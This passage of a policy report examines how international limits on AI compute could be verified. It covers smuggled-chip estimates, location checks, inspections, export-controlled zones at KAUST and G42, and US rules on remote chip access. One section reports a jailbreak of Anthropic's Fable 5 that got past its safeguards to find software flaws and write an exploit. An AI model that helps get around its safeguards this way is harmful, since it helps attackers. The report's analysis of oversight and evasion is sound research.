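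Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s diverted or missing from the legal supply chain. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore reduced the total, then increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

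The other method estimates sales on the Chinese black market by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for buyers who bypass the dealers, which brought the estimate to about 700,000. The approach comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These suggested a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

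The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% that draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total smuggled is about 160,000 at a discovery rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25%, and 1.3 million at 10%.

Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may also be in the known cases, so the figures cannot be added together, but the gap makes a total far below Epoch AI's lower bound hard to believe.

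These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which a US rule of November 2026 restricts.

### The first declaration

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would list its chips in the first months. China could choose to list only the 1.12 million H100-equivalents it bought legally or made itself, and its list would still match the sales records. By Epoch AI's central estimate, that list would omit 37% of the chips in the country, with a range of 21% to 59%.

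The United States could object that the list was too short but could not say by how much, because any total from 1.4 to 2.7 million chips would fit the estimate. The Chinese government may not know the total either. Small dealers handled many of the chips, and selling them is legal in China, so the authorities had little reason to keep records. Owners have a reason not to declare their chips, because doing so could expose their suppliers to American prosecution. An amnesty for past purchases would make honest declarations more likely, but the United States would have to forgive violations it is now prosecuting.

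China would have a similar difficulty with the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that belong to "other" owners, many of them presumably outside China.

### Narrowing the gap

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, and that finding large data centers is not enough because chips spread over many buildings can work together.

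Tracking chips from the factory would soon cover most of the world's computing power. The amount sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock also grew at that rate, tracked chips would make up 60% of it after one year and 84% after two. Hidden chips that started at 5% of the total would fall to 2% and then 0.8%. But they would be as powerful as before, so tracking would stop the problem from growing without solving it. If the agreement also capped chip production, the hidden share would fall more slowly.

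A location check uses the time that signals take to travel. A computer at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that returns within five milliseconds comes from at most 500 kilometers away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot reply early to seem closer. Scher and Thiergart note that the key is the weak point. Someone who extracted it could put a copy in a computer at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. The check also needs new chips or an added processor, so it would help keep declared chips in place but would not find a smuggled chip that never replies.

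Inspectors can look for hidden chips in person. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists places where an operator might put them, including among the declared servers, in secret rooms, and in areas that supposedly contain no chips. During a visit, an operator could also move chips into rooms that inspectors have already checked. Comparing the building with its design plans would help expose secret rooms.

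Advance notice makes it much easier to deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes an investigation by the news outlet The Information, which reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong. Short notice leaves less time for this, but inspectors still need an address to visit.

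Whistleblowers can reveal where an undeclared site is, and the chance that one comes forward depends on how many people know about it. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, a site known to five people would have about a 5% chance of exposure that year. With 50 people the chance would be about 40%, and with 500 about 99%. A government can lower these odds by telling workers little and threatening those who talk, so a small site run by a few trusted engineers might stay secret for years.

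### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could avoid large buildings by spreading the chips across thousands of small buildings and connecting them over the internet. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids this, since it treats chips that work together as one cluster. But if inspectors found a single group of 16 chips, its owner could deny any link to the others.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how well such a network would train a model. Based on the results, MIRI proposes also limiting unregistered clusters to 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this limit, a violator could use slow chips with plenty of memory. For example, a cluster of 64 chips, each with a quarter of an H100's speed and the same memory, would stay within the limit on computing power, but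 the memory limit would allow only 16 of them. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones and requires five times as many sites.

The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and repair equipment. Whistleblowers are most useful here, because scattering the chips hides them from satellites but means many more people know about them. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay hidden. This is plausible for the largest models, but the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to untried scales, and a smaller model would need fewer sites.

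### A hidden 5% under two thresholds

Proposed ceilings on training compute range from 10^24 FLOP, proposed by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 FLOP, in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Suppose that Arden, the invented country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, declares 95% of them and hides the other 50,000. The hidden chips run at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, as in the earlier examples.

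| Where Arden hides the 50,000 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 11 hours | 15 months |
| 50 sites of 1,000, each working alone | 23 days | 64 years |
| 500 sites of 100, each working alone | 8 months | 640 years |

Under the high threshold, Arden has to use nearly all its hidden chips together for more than a year. A single site would draw about 50 MW, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it. Scattered sites would need to communicate constantly. Brenn could tolerate a 5% error in Arden's declaration if it could find the site and respond within 15 months.

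Under the low threshold, each of the 50 sites could train a forbidden model in just over three weeks without contacting the others. Each would draw about 1 MW, far below what satellites reliably detect. Brenn could find 49 of them and still fail to prevent a violation. To be confident that no site of 1,000 chips remained, it would need a declaration accurate to 0.1%. Epoch AI's estimates of the world's chips are far less precise than that.

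A high threshold does not stay safe, however. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. Hidden chips that pose little danger when Arden signs could then train that model in half a day, so Brenn would have to find them in the early years of the agreement.

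## Separated compute zones already operating under export licences

Sellers need a US export license to ship advanced American AI chips to many countries, and the license can limit who uses the chips and for what. A buyer that accepts such terms in effect partitions its computers, with stricter rules for the licensed chips than for the rest.

### The AI chips at a Saudi university

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) owns a supercomputer called Shaheen III, which has one section of ordinary processors and a separate GPU partition. The GPU partition has 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which contains an H100. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025), HPE, which built the supercomputer, transferred ownership of these chips in October 2025 under the conditions of a US export licence. KAUST planned to use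 them for Arabic language models, a simulation of the Arabian Peninsula's climate, automated chemistry and the diagnosis of rare diseases.

A researcher cannot simply connect to the chips from a laptop. The steps appear in KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, the guide for users:

1. Off campus, the researcher first joins the university's private network. On campus, two Wi-Fi networks and the wired sockets in nine buildings give access.
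2. The researcher opens a virtual desktop, a computer that runs at KAUST and appears in a browser window. This takes a password and a second proof of identity.
3. From the virtual desktop, the researcher logs in to a gateway machine and from there to the GPU partition.

Users of the GPU partition have separate accounts, with names that start with "s-", and their working files go to encrypted storage, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026). Researchers reach the chips through the virtual desktop, which runs on a machine that KAUST controls, so the university could record sessions or block file transfers at a single point.

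KAUST also restricts access for users who travel to countries in Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A professor who can use the chips in Saudi Arabia may therefore be unable to use them from Beijing.

The rules for Shaheen III's ordinary processors are looser in some ways than those for its GPU partition and stricter in others. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers the ordinary processors and a smaller cluster, but not the GPU partition. It opens the ordinary processors to organizations and citizens of countries in two American "computer tiers", one of which includes China and Russia. Applicants must pass a check against the US government's list of sanctioned and restricted parties. Approved users may work only in listed fields, such as desalination, crops and climate, and may not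 do military or intelligence work or help to develop weapons, rockets or military drones. A Chinese university could in principle apply to use the ordinary processors, although KAUST's own staff face restrictions on the GPU partition when they are in China.

In practice, few people at foreign institutions seem to lead projects. KAUST's *Shaheen III HPC 101* (2025), a set of training slides, lists 19 Saudi universities and 10 Saudi companies and agencies as the affiliations of project leaders from outside KAUST.

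KAUST also temporarily rents 128 H100 and H200 chips from a cloud provider, in a cluster called Orix. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) sets the strictest rules, excluding even informal outside collaborators.

| | Ordinary processors | GPU partition | Orix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may apply | KAUST members, and outside organizations from listed countries | Holders of a separate "s-" account | KAUST members on an approved list |
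| How they get in | Individual application; outsiders send a copy of their passport | Virtual desktop with a second proof of identity | Personal cryptographic key; no passwords |
| Main limit on use | Listed research fields | 64 chips per user, unless the user justifies more | Internal KAUST projects only |

The passport requirement comes from KAUST's *Apply for Access*. Researchers also can't easily get around the partition by buying their own chips, because KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires an export review of requests for high-performance GPUs, including single cards for a desktop computer.

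### What KAUST's checks can establish

These controls mainly establish who is using the machine and reveal much less about what the chips are doing. Leaders of projects on the ordinary processors describe the planned work in a proposal and report progress at least every three months, but they are reporting on their own work. On Orix, KAUST logs and monitors all use and can audit it. None of the published procedures includes re-running a sample of users' work.

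The stated purpose of the limit of 64 chips per user is to make users justify large requests and show that their programs can use more chips efficiently, but it also restricts what one person can compute. At half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, as in the earlier examples, 64 H100s would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, while all 2,800 chips together would take about eight days. Exceptions to the limit would therefore matter a lot to a treaty inspector, and KAUST itself decides whether to grant them.

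The university has kept such a system going for 17 years. The terms of use in KAUST (2024) list 13 versions between October 2009 and March 2024. That October, KAUST replaced them with the current procedures, which added data science and engineering to the permitted fields and military work to the explicit bans. KAUST also warns in the procedures that they will change whenever American export policy does. The separation has lasted partly because KAUST keeps revising it to follow that policy. For most of those 17 years, however, the system covered ordinary supercomputers. The GPU partition has operated only since 2026, so there is little experience yet with chips that many more people would want to misuse.

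### G42 and the licenses for the Gulf

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has its own protected zone for US-controlled technology, the Regulated Technology Environment. It had to wait for chips under a May 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that could bring up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE. The first licenses under the agreement went to American companies with data centers in the UAE and excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that approvals moved slowly until November 2025.

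That month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's newest chips. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licensed KAUST's chips, works with them on compliance monitoring, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

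The announced terms are general, and they leave open how many inspectors visit, what the companies report and how often. KAUST's login steps are public, so an outsider can at least look for gaps in them. With G42, an outsider has to reason from what any protected zone needs:

| Control | What it can stop | How a determined operator could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical: locked halls, guards, a register of serial numbers | Somebody carrying chips away | Rent the chips to a barred customer over the internet |
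| Personnel: background checks and a list of approved staff | A barred person getting a key or an account | Have an approved employee run the barred customer's work |
| Logging: records of logins, jobs and data transfers | Unnoticed use by outsiders | Edit the records, if the operator keeps them |

The controls work against employees and intruders as long as the company wants to comply. If the company wants to cheat, it operates the first two controls itself, and the third depends on how the logs are kept. The public terms of the G42 licence include nothing like the recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed for operators who might cheat.

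### The rule on remote access

A data center can follow every condition on who owns its chips and still rent them to a company that is barred from buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became a business. In October 2023, the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

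An American rule that was published and took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips going to data centers outside the United States that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement depends on the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing, so it applies equally to data centers in Norway and Malaysia.

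A license is required above 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, rounds this to 750. The rule covers access through intermediaries and adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads. An operator renting out 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings would therefore still need a license. Facilities with only a digital link count too, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

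Lawyers' summaries leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each company separately or to all of them combined. National Law Review (2026) describes it as access for "a company" with headquarters in a listed country, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to access for such entities in general. A data center that rents 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies would be under a per-company limit but more than six times over a combined one.

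The duty to get a license can also arise years after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian data center bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to European carmakers. If it signs a contract in 2027 to rent 1,000 of them (15.8 million TPP) to a Chinese company, it needs a license even though no chip crosses a border. A seller that ships chips without a license must tell the buyer about this duty in advance. According to Jones Day, a license is also necessary if somebody uses the rented chips to train models for companies from the listed countries, so a developer elsewhere cannot do the training for them without one.

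Sellers need a license if they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under American export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. They must ask whether the data center's customers belong to companies from the listed countries. If the data center can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt.

Data centers already above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue their existing services. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who do not will face future export restrictions. Shipments already in transit can proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

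The limit does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, if the operator files a notice. The rule thus separates computing by kind, but it includes no technical test for doing so. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely diversion points. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the buyer, destination, product, TPP and quantity each month. These reports would give the United States part of the chip register that the treaty drafts call for, although only the American government would see it.

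### How well the rule can be checked

The new rule relies almost entirely on what customers and operators declare about themselves. A location check of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe would not help, because a chip rented to a forbidden customer stays at its licensed location. A Chinese company could rent through a firm in a third country whose owners hide the connection, and the data center's operator might honestly report that it has no Chinese customers. This would take less effort than copying serial numbers to fool inspectors, which smugglers have done, according to Allen's testimony.

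Other governments may be able to help. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. A data center that uses power around the clock but cannot name enough customers to explain that use would warrant an inspection. The US bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing.

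The size of the trigger also matters. The next table compares the limits in this section with the treaty draft's thresholds, again assuming that chips run at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It counts each of G42's chips as one H100, but they are faster, so the times in the last row are too long.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user on KAUST's GPU partition | 64 | 4 days | 1 year |
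| Remote access without a license | 758 | 7 hours | 31 days |
| All of KAUST's GPU partition | 2,800 | 2 hours | 8 days |
| G42's licensed chips | 35,000 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |

A Chinese company that stays just under the remote-access limit could do as much computing in four months as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. It could also rent the same amount from several unconnected operators and use the clusters together over the internet. The sites would arguably be linked because they share a workload, but each operator would see only its own part and have no reason to report anything. The rule is meant to make it difficult to train a leading model on rented chips, and it does, but it would be far too loose as a limit in a treaty that aimed to stop training above 10^24 FLOP.

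### An interim rule on uncertain legal ground

The regulation is an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect at once. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can then revise it. "Interim" refers to this procedure, and the rule's published summary sets no end date, so the rule may remain interim for years.

A court could overturn the bureau's position that the 2023 rule prohibited the rentals all along, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Companies that relied on the advice have an obvious reason to sue.

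The rule may have weak support within the government too. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published in January 2025 and never enforced.

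### Why buyers accept the conditions

KAUST and G42 accept outside control over their own machines because they want the chips, and probably more of them later. Avenhaus's condition for deterrence shows how much the prospect of later deliveries helps. Suppose an operator could gain 10 by secretly renting chips to a barred customer but, if caught, would lose future deliveries worth 40 and repairs and software support worth 10. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or 17%. After the last delivery, the operator has only the support to lose, and the required chance rises to 50%. If it finds most of its support elsewhere and would lose only 2, the required chance rises to 83%.

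A supplier therefore has most influence while the buyer is still waiting for chips, and delivering 35,000 at a time preserves more of that influence than delivering 500,000 at once. Withdrawing support is a weaker threat, since buyers in China acquire smuggled chips with no prospect of official support.

Only the United States has this leverage. It can inspect KAUST's arrangements and refuse the next license, but KAUST has no right to inspect an American data center and nothing to withhold if the terms change. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to accept inspection by a rival, and neither could stop the other's computing by refusing to sell. China already makes some of its own AI chips. Separate accounts, restricted locations and controlled logins are ordinary engineering and could carry over to such a treaty, but the parties would need another penalty to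 replace the threat of lost deliveries. A license also wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because the stronger party in these cases can rewrite the conditions whenever it likes.

### Audits and paid consultants

Most audit results from the licensed sites are unpublished. Outsiders can read some of the rules but can't tell how often somebody breaks them, how many violations inspectors find or what happens next. A long period without a public scandal is weak evidence of compliance, because outsiders wouldn't see violations that went undetected or were kept confidential.

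Independent security firms could help to fill this gap. Their staff know how to test locks, logins and logs, and a government may let a private company into a building where it would refuse a rival's officials. But a consultancy that an operator pays to design its controls is an unreliable judge of how well they work, because it has reason to describe its own design favorably and might lose the next contract if its report is damaging.

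Underreporting can greatly weaken deterrence even if the firm is technically excellent. If its testers find 90% of violations but report only half of what they find, the chance that a violation comes to light is 45%. In the original example from Avenhaus's theory, where a violator gains 10 if undetected and loses 5 if caught, deterrence requires a 67% chance, so the firm would have to report about three quarters of its findings. Even perfect detection would raise the chance only to 50% if the firm still reported half its findings.

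Under an agreement between rivals, the parties could pay the firm jointly, forbid it to test controls that it designed, and have it send its findings to both governments at the same time. They could also let inspectors from either side repeat a few of its tests without notice. KAUST would be an easy place to try this because the GPU partition is small, its login procedure is public and its users have already agreed to follow American rules. A trial there could measure how many planted violations a hired firm finds and how many it reports.

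## Temporary AI restrictions since 2025 and how they ended

KAUST and G42 still operate their licensed zones, so neither can show how a partition ends. Since 2025, governments, a company and a school district have placed several other temporary restrictions on AI chips and models, and some have already ended or come up for renewal. They are limited evidence, because nobody designed them as tests and there are too few to average. The larger ones had stated terms for how long they would last, but those terms were a poor guide to their actual duration.

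### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

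The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no condition for lifting the requirement.

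American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Texas as well as a customer in Paris, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Payment cards and internet addresses suggest where customers are, but not their nationality.

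Checking people at login would not have been enough either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), many companies build a model into their own software, which may pass on a foreign employee's request without anyone logging in to Anthropic. Even a nationality check that stopped 99% of a service's foreign users would, if there were 10 million of them, leave 100,000 using the model without a license. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by shutting down the whole service, which also cut off its American customers.

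### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report in which Amazon researchers described a "jailbreak" that got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

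Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own risk evaluation and denied that a phone call had prompted it. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

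Anthropic objected to the evidence. It had initially received only a verbal account of the jailbreak, and the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight reproduced the single exploit. It also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear, public rules. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

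Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it compared, so others can repeat the test. The government has not published its evaluation. But Anthropic's argument is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A foreign intelligence service would want that ability, whether or not the Amazon jailbreak was serious.

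The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 power over emerging technologies and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in treating a model itself as controlled technology and remote use of it as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. BIS's November rule on rented chips raises a similar doubt about its powers.

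### From nationality to employer to request

The restrictions were lifted in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list that included more than 100 American institutions. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and did not mention Fable 5.

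Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus returned first. Anthropic could identify every organization that used it, and each organization could identify its staff. Fable 5 had far more users, and nobody had registered them. Access now depended on a person's employer, and foreigners at approved organizations no longer needed a license.

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to major new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that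 Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks.

For the public, restrictions based on the type of request had replaced restrictions based on nationality. Software can apply such a rule to every request without knowing who sent it. The software makes mistakes, but users who are wrongly refused lose an answer and keep access to the service.

Restricting access by nationality can work where people apply individually. For example, outsiders who want to use KAUST's ordinary processors first send a copy of their passport. For a government to restrict a public AI service this way, both the service and the companies that build its model into their products would need identity checks in place before the order.

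The partition was easy to reverse, since the company could restore a model without rebuilding anything, and it is just as easy to impose again. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. It is unclear whether the 18 days reduced any danger. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

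### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was far more carefully designed than the June order, and nobody ever enforced it. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It divided the world into three tiers, which Mondaq (2025) describes:

- Tier 1, 18 countries: companies based there could receive advanced chips without a license.
- Tier 2, most of the world: buyers needed a license, a special authorization for their data center or an exception.
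- Tier 3, China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo: exports remained essentially banned.

Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. This quota, about 50,000 H100s, was the same for every country in the tier, however large. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterward. Data centers that met strict security conditions could get separate allocations that did not count against the national quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

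American policy quickly moved away from this design. An agreement in May 2025 could bring up to 500,000 advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, ten times the ordinary Tier 2 quota, even before counting the greater speed of newer chips.

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, the same period that the treaty drafts allow for gathering chips. The 120 days extended into the next administration. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule. Kessler told staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

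The withdrawal took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the 2025 announcement, which told officials not to enforce a rule against anyone, was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

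The Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect a year after the government had dropped it. Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it, because the government has five years to prosecute export violations and it was unclear how a replacement rule would treat past sales. BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented chips.

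During those 18 months, Chinese companies kept renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia. The threshold BIS set in November is lower than the one it had abandoned. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a license as the new threshold does.

Because the quotas never applied, we cannot tell from this case whether countries would have respected them. It does show that a detailed text and a three-year plan do little to protect a partition whose main supporters are about to leave office. It also shows why inspectors have to check whether officials apply a limit. If Arden's laws still contained a limit on training but its officials had orders to ignore it, an inspector from Brenn who read only the laws would see no change.

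### The trade truce and the Affiliates Rule

The United States has also used a chip-related restriction as a bargaining tool. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. Until September 2025, their unlisted subsidiaries could usually still buy those goods. BIS then issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% would together bring a subsidiary under the rule.

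The rule applied for 42 days, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Under a truce reached in Busan, South Korea, the United States suspended the rule for a year, and China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and put it back from 10 November 2026, so the restriction would return if officials did nothing. This resembles a snapback, a clause that restores earlier restrictions when a party breaks the terms, but a date triggers it instead of a violation. Both governments had to act to keep the truce, whereas under Finke's proposed five-year treaty a failure to agree would probably let the limits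 lapse.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the US-China trade truce, to 10 January, on 23 September 2026, a day before Xi Jinping's talks with President Trump. He said the governments wanted to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He also wanted to see whether China would carry out its promises more fully, according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10*. China was buying the promised soybeans but was behind on other farm products. The Chinese government welcomed the extension as a source of stability, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

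However, announcing the extension did not change the regulation. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), companies could only assume that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published the formal notice on 9 November, one day before the rule was due to take effect again. Exporters had waited 47 days for the notice, which gave them legal certainty for 62 days.

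Since then, the two leaders have met in Shenzhen and the United States has restricted rented chips, but the suspension of the Affiliates Rule has continued. BIS has neither repealed nor revised the rule, and it has postponed its response to public comments. The rule is due to return on 10 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). What happens to it may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on export policy.

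### What a two-month renewal is worth

Short renewals let each side agree to two more months at little risk and review the other's record before committing again. Because the restrictions could return, both sides also have a reason to keep talking. Koremenos's case for limited terms also applies here.

But a near end date weakens deterrence, as in the earlier example of a party that gains 10 by cheating and, if caught, loses future cooperation worth 0.5 a month. The next table applies those numbers to terms of different lengths, measured at the start of each term, and assumes that both sides agree on how likely each renewal is.

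| Term | Expected length of cooperation | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two months, no renewal expected | 2 months | 91% |
| Two months, each renewal 50% likely | 4 months | 83% |
| Two months, each renewal 80% likely | 10 months | 67% |
| Two months, each renewal 90% likely | 20 months | 50% |
| One firm year, no renewal expected | 12 months | 63% |

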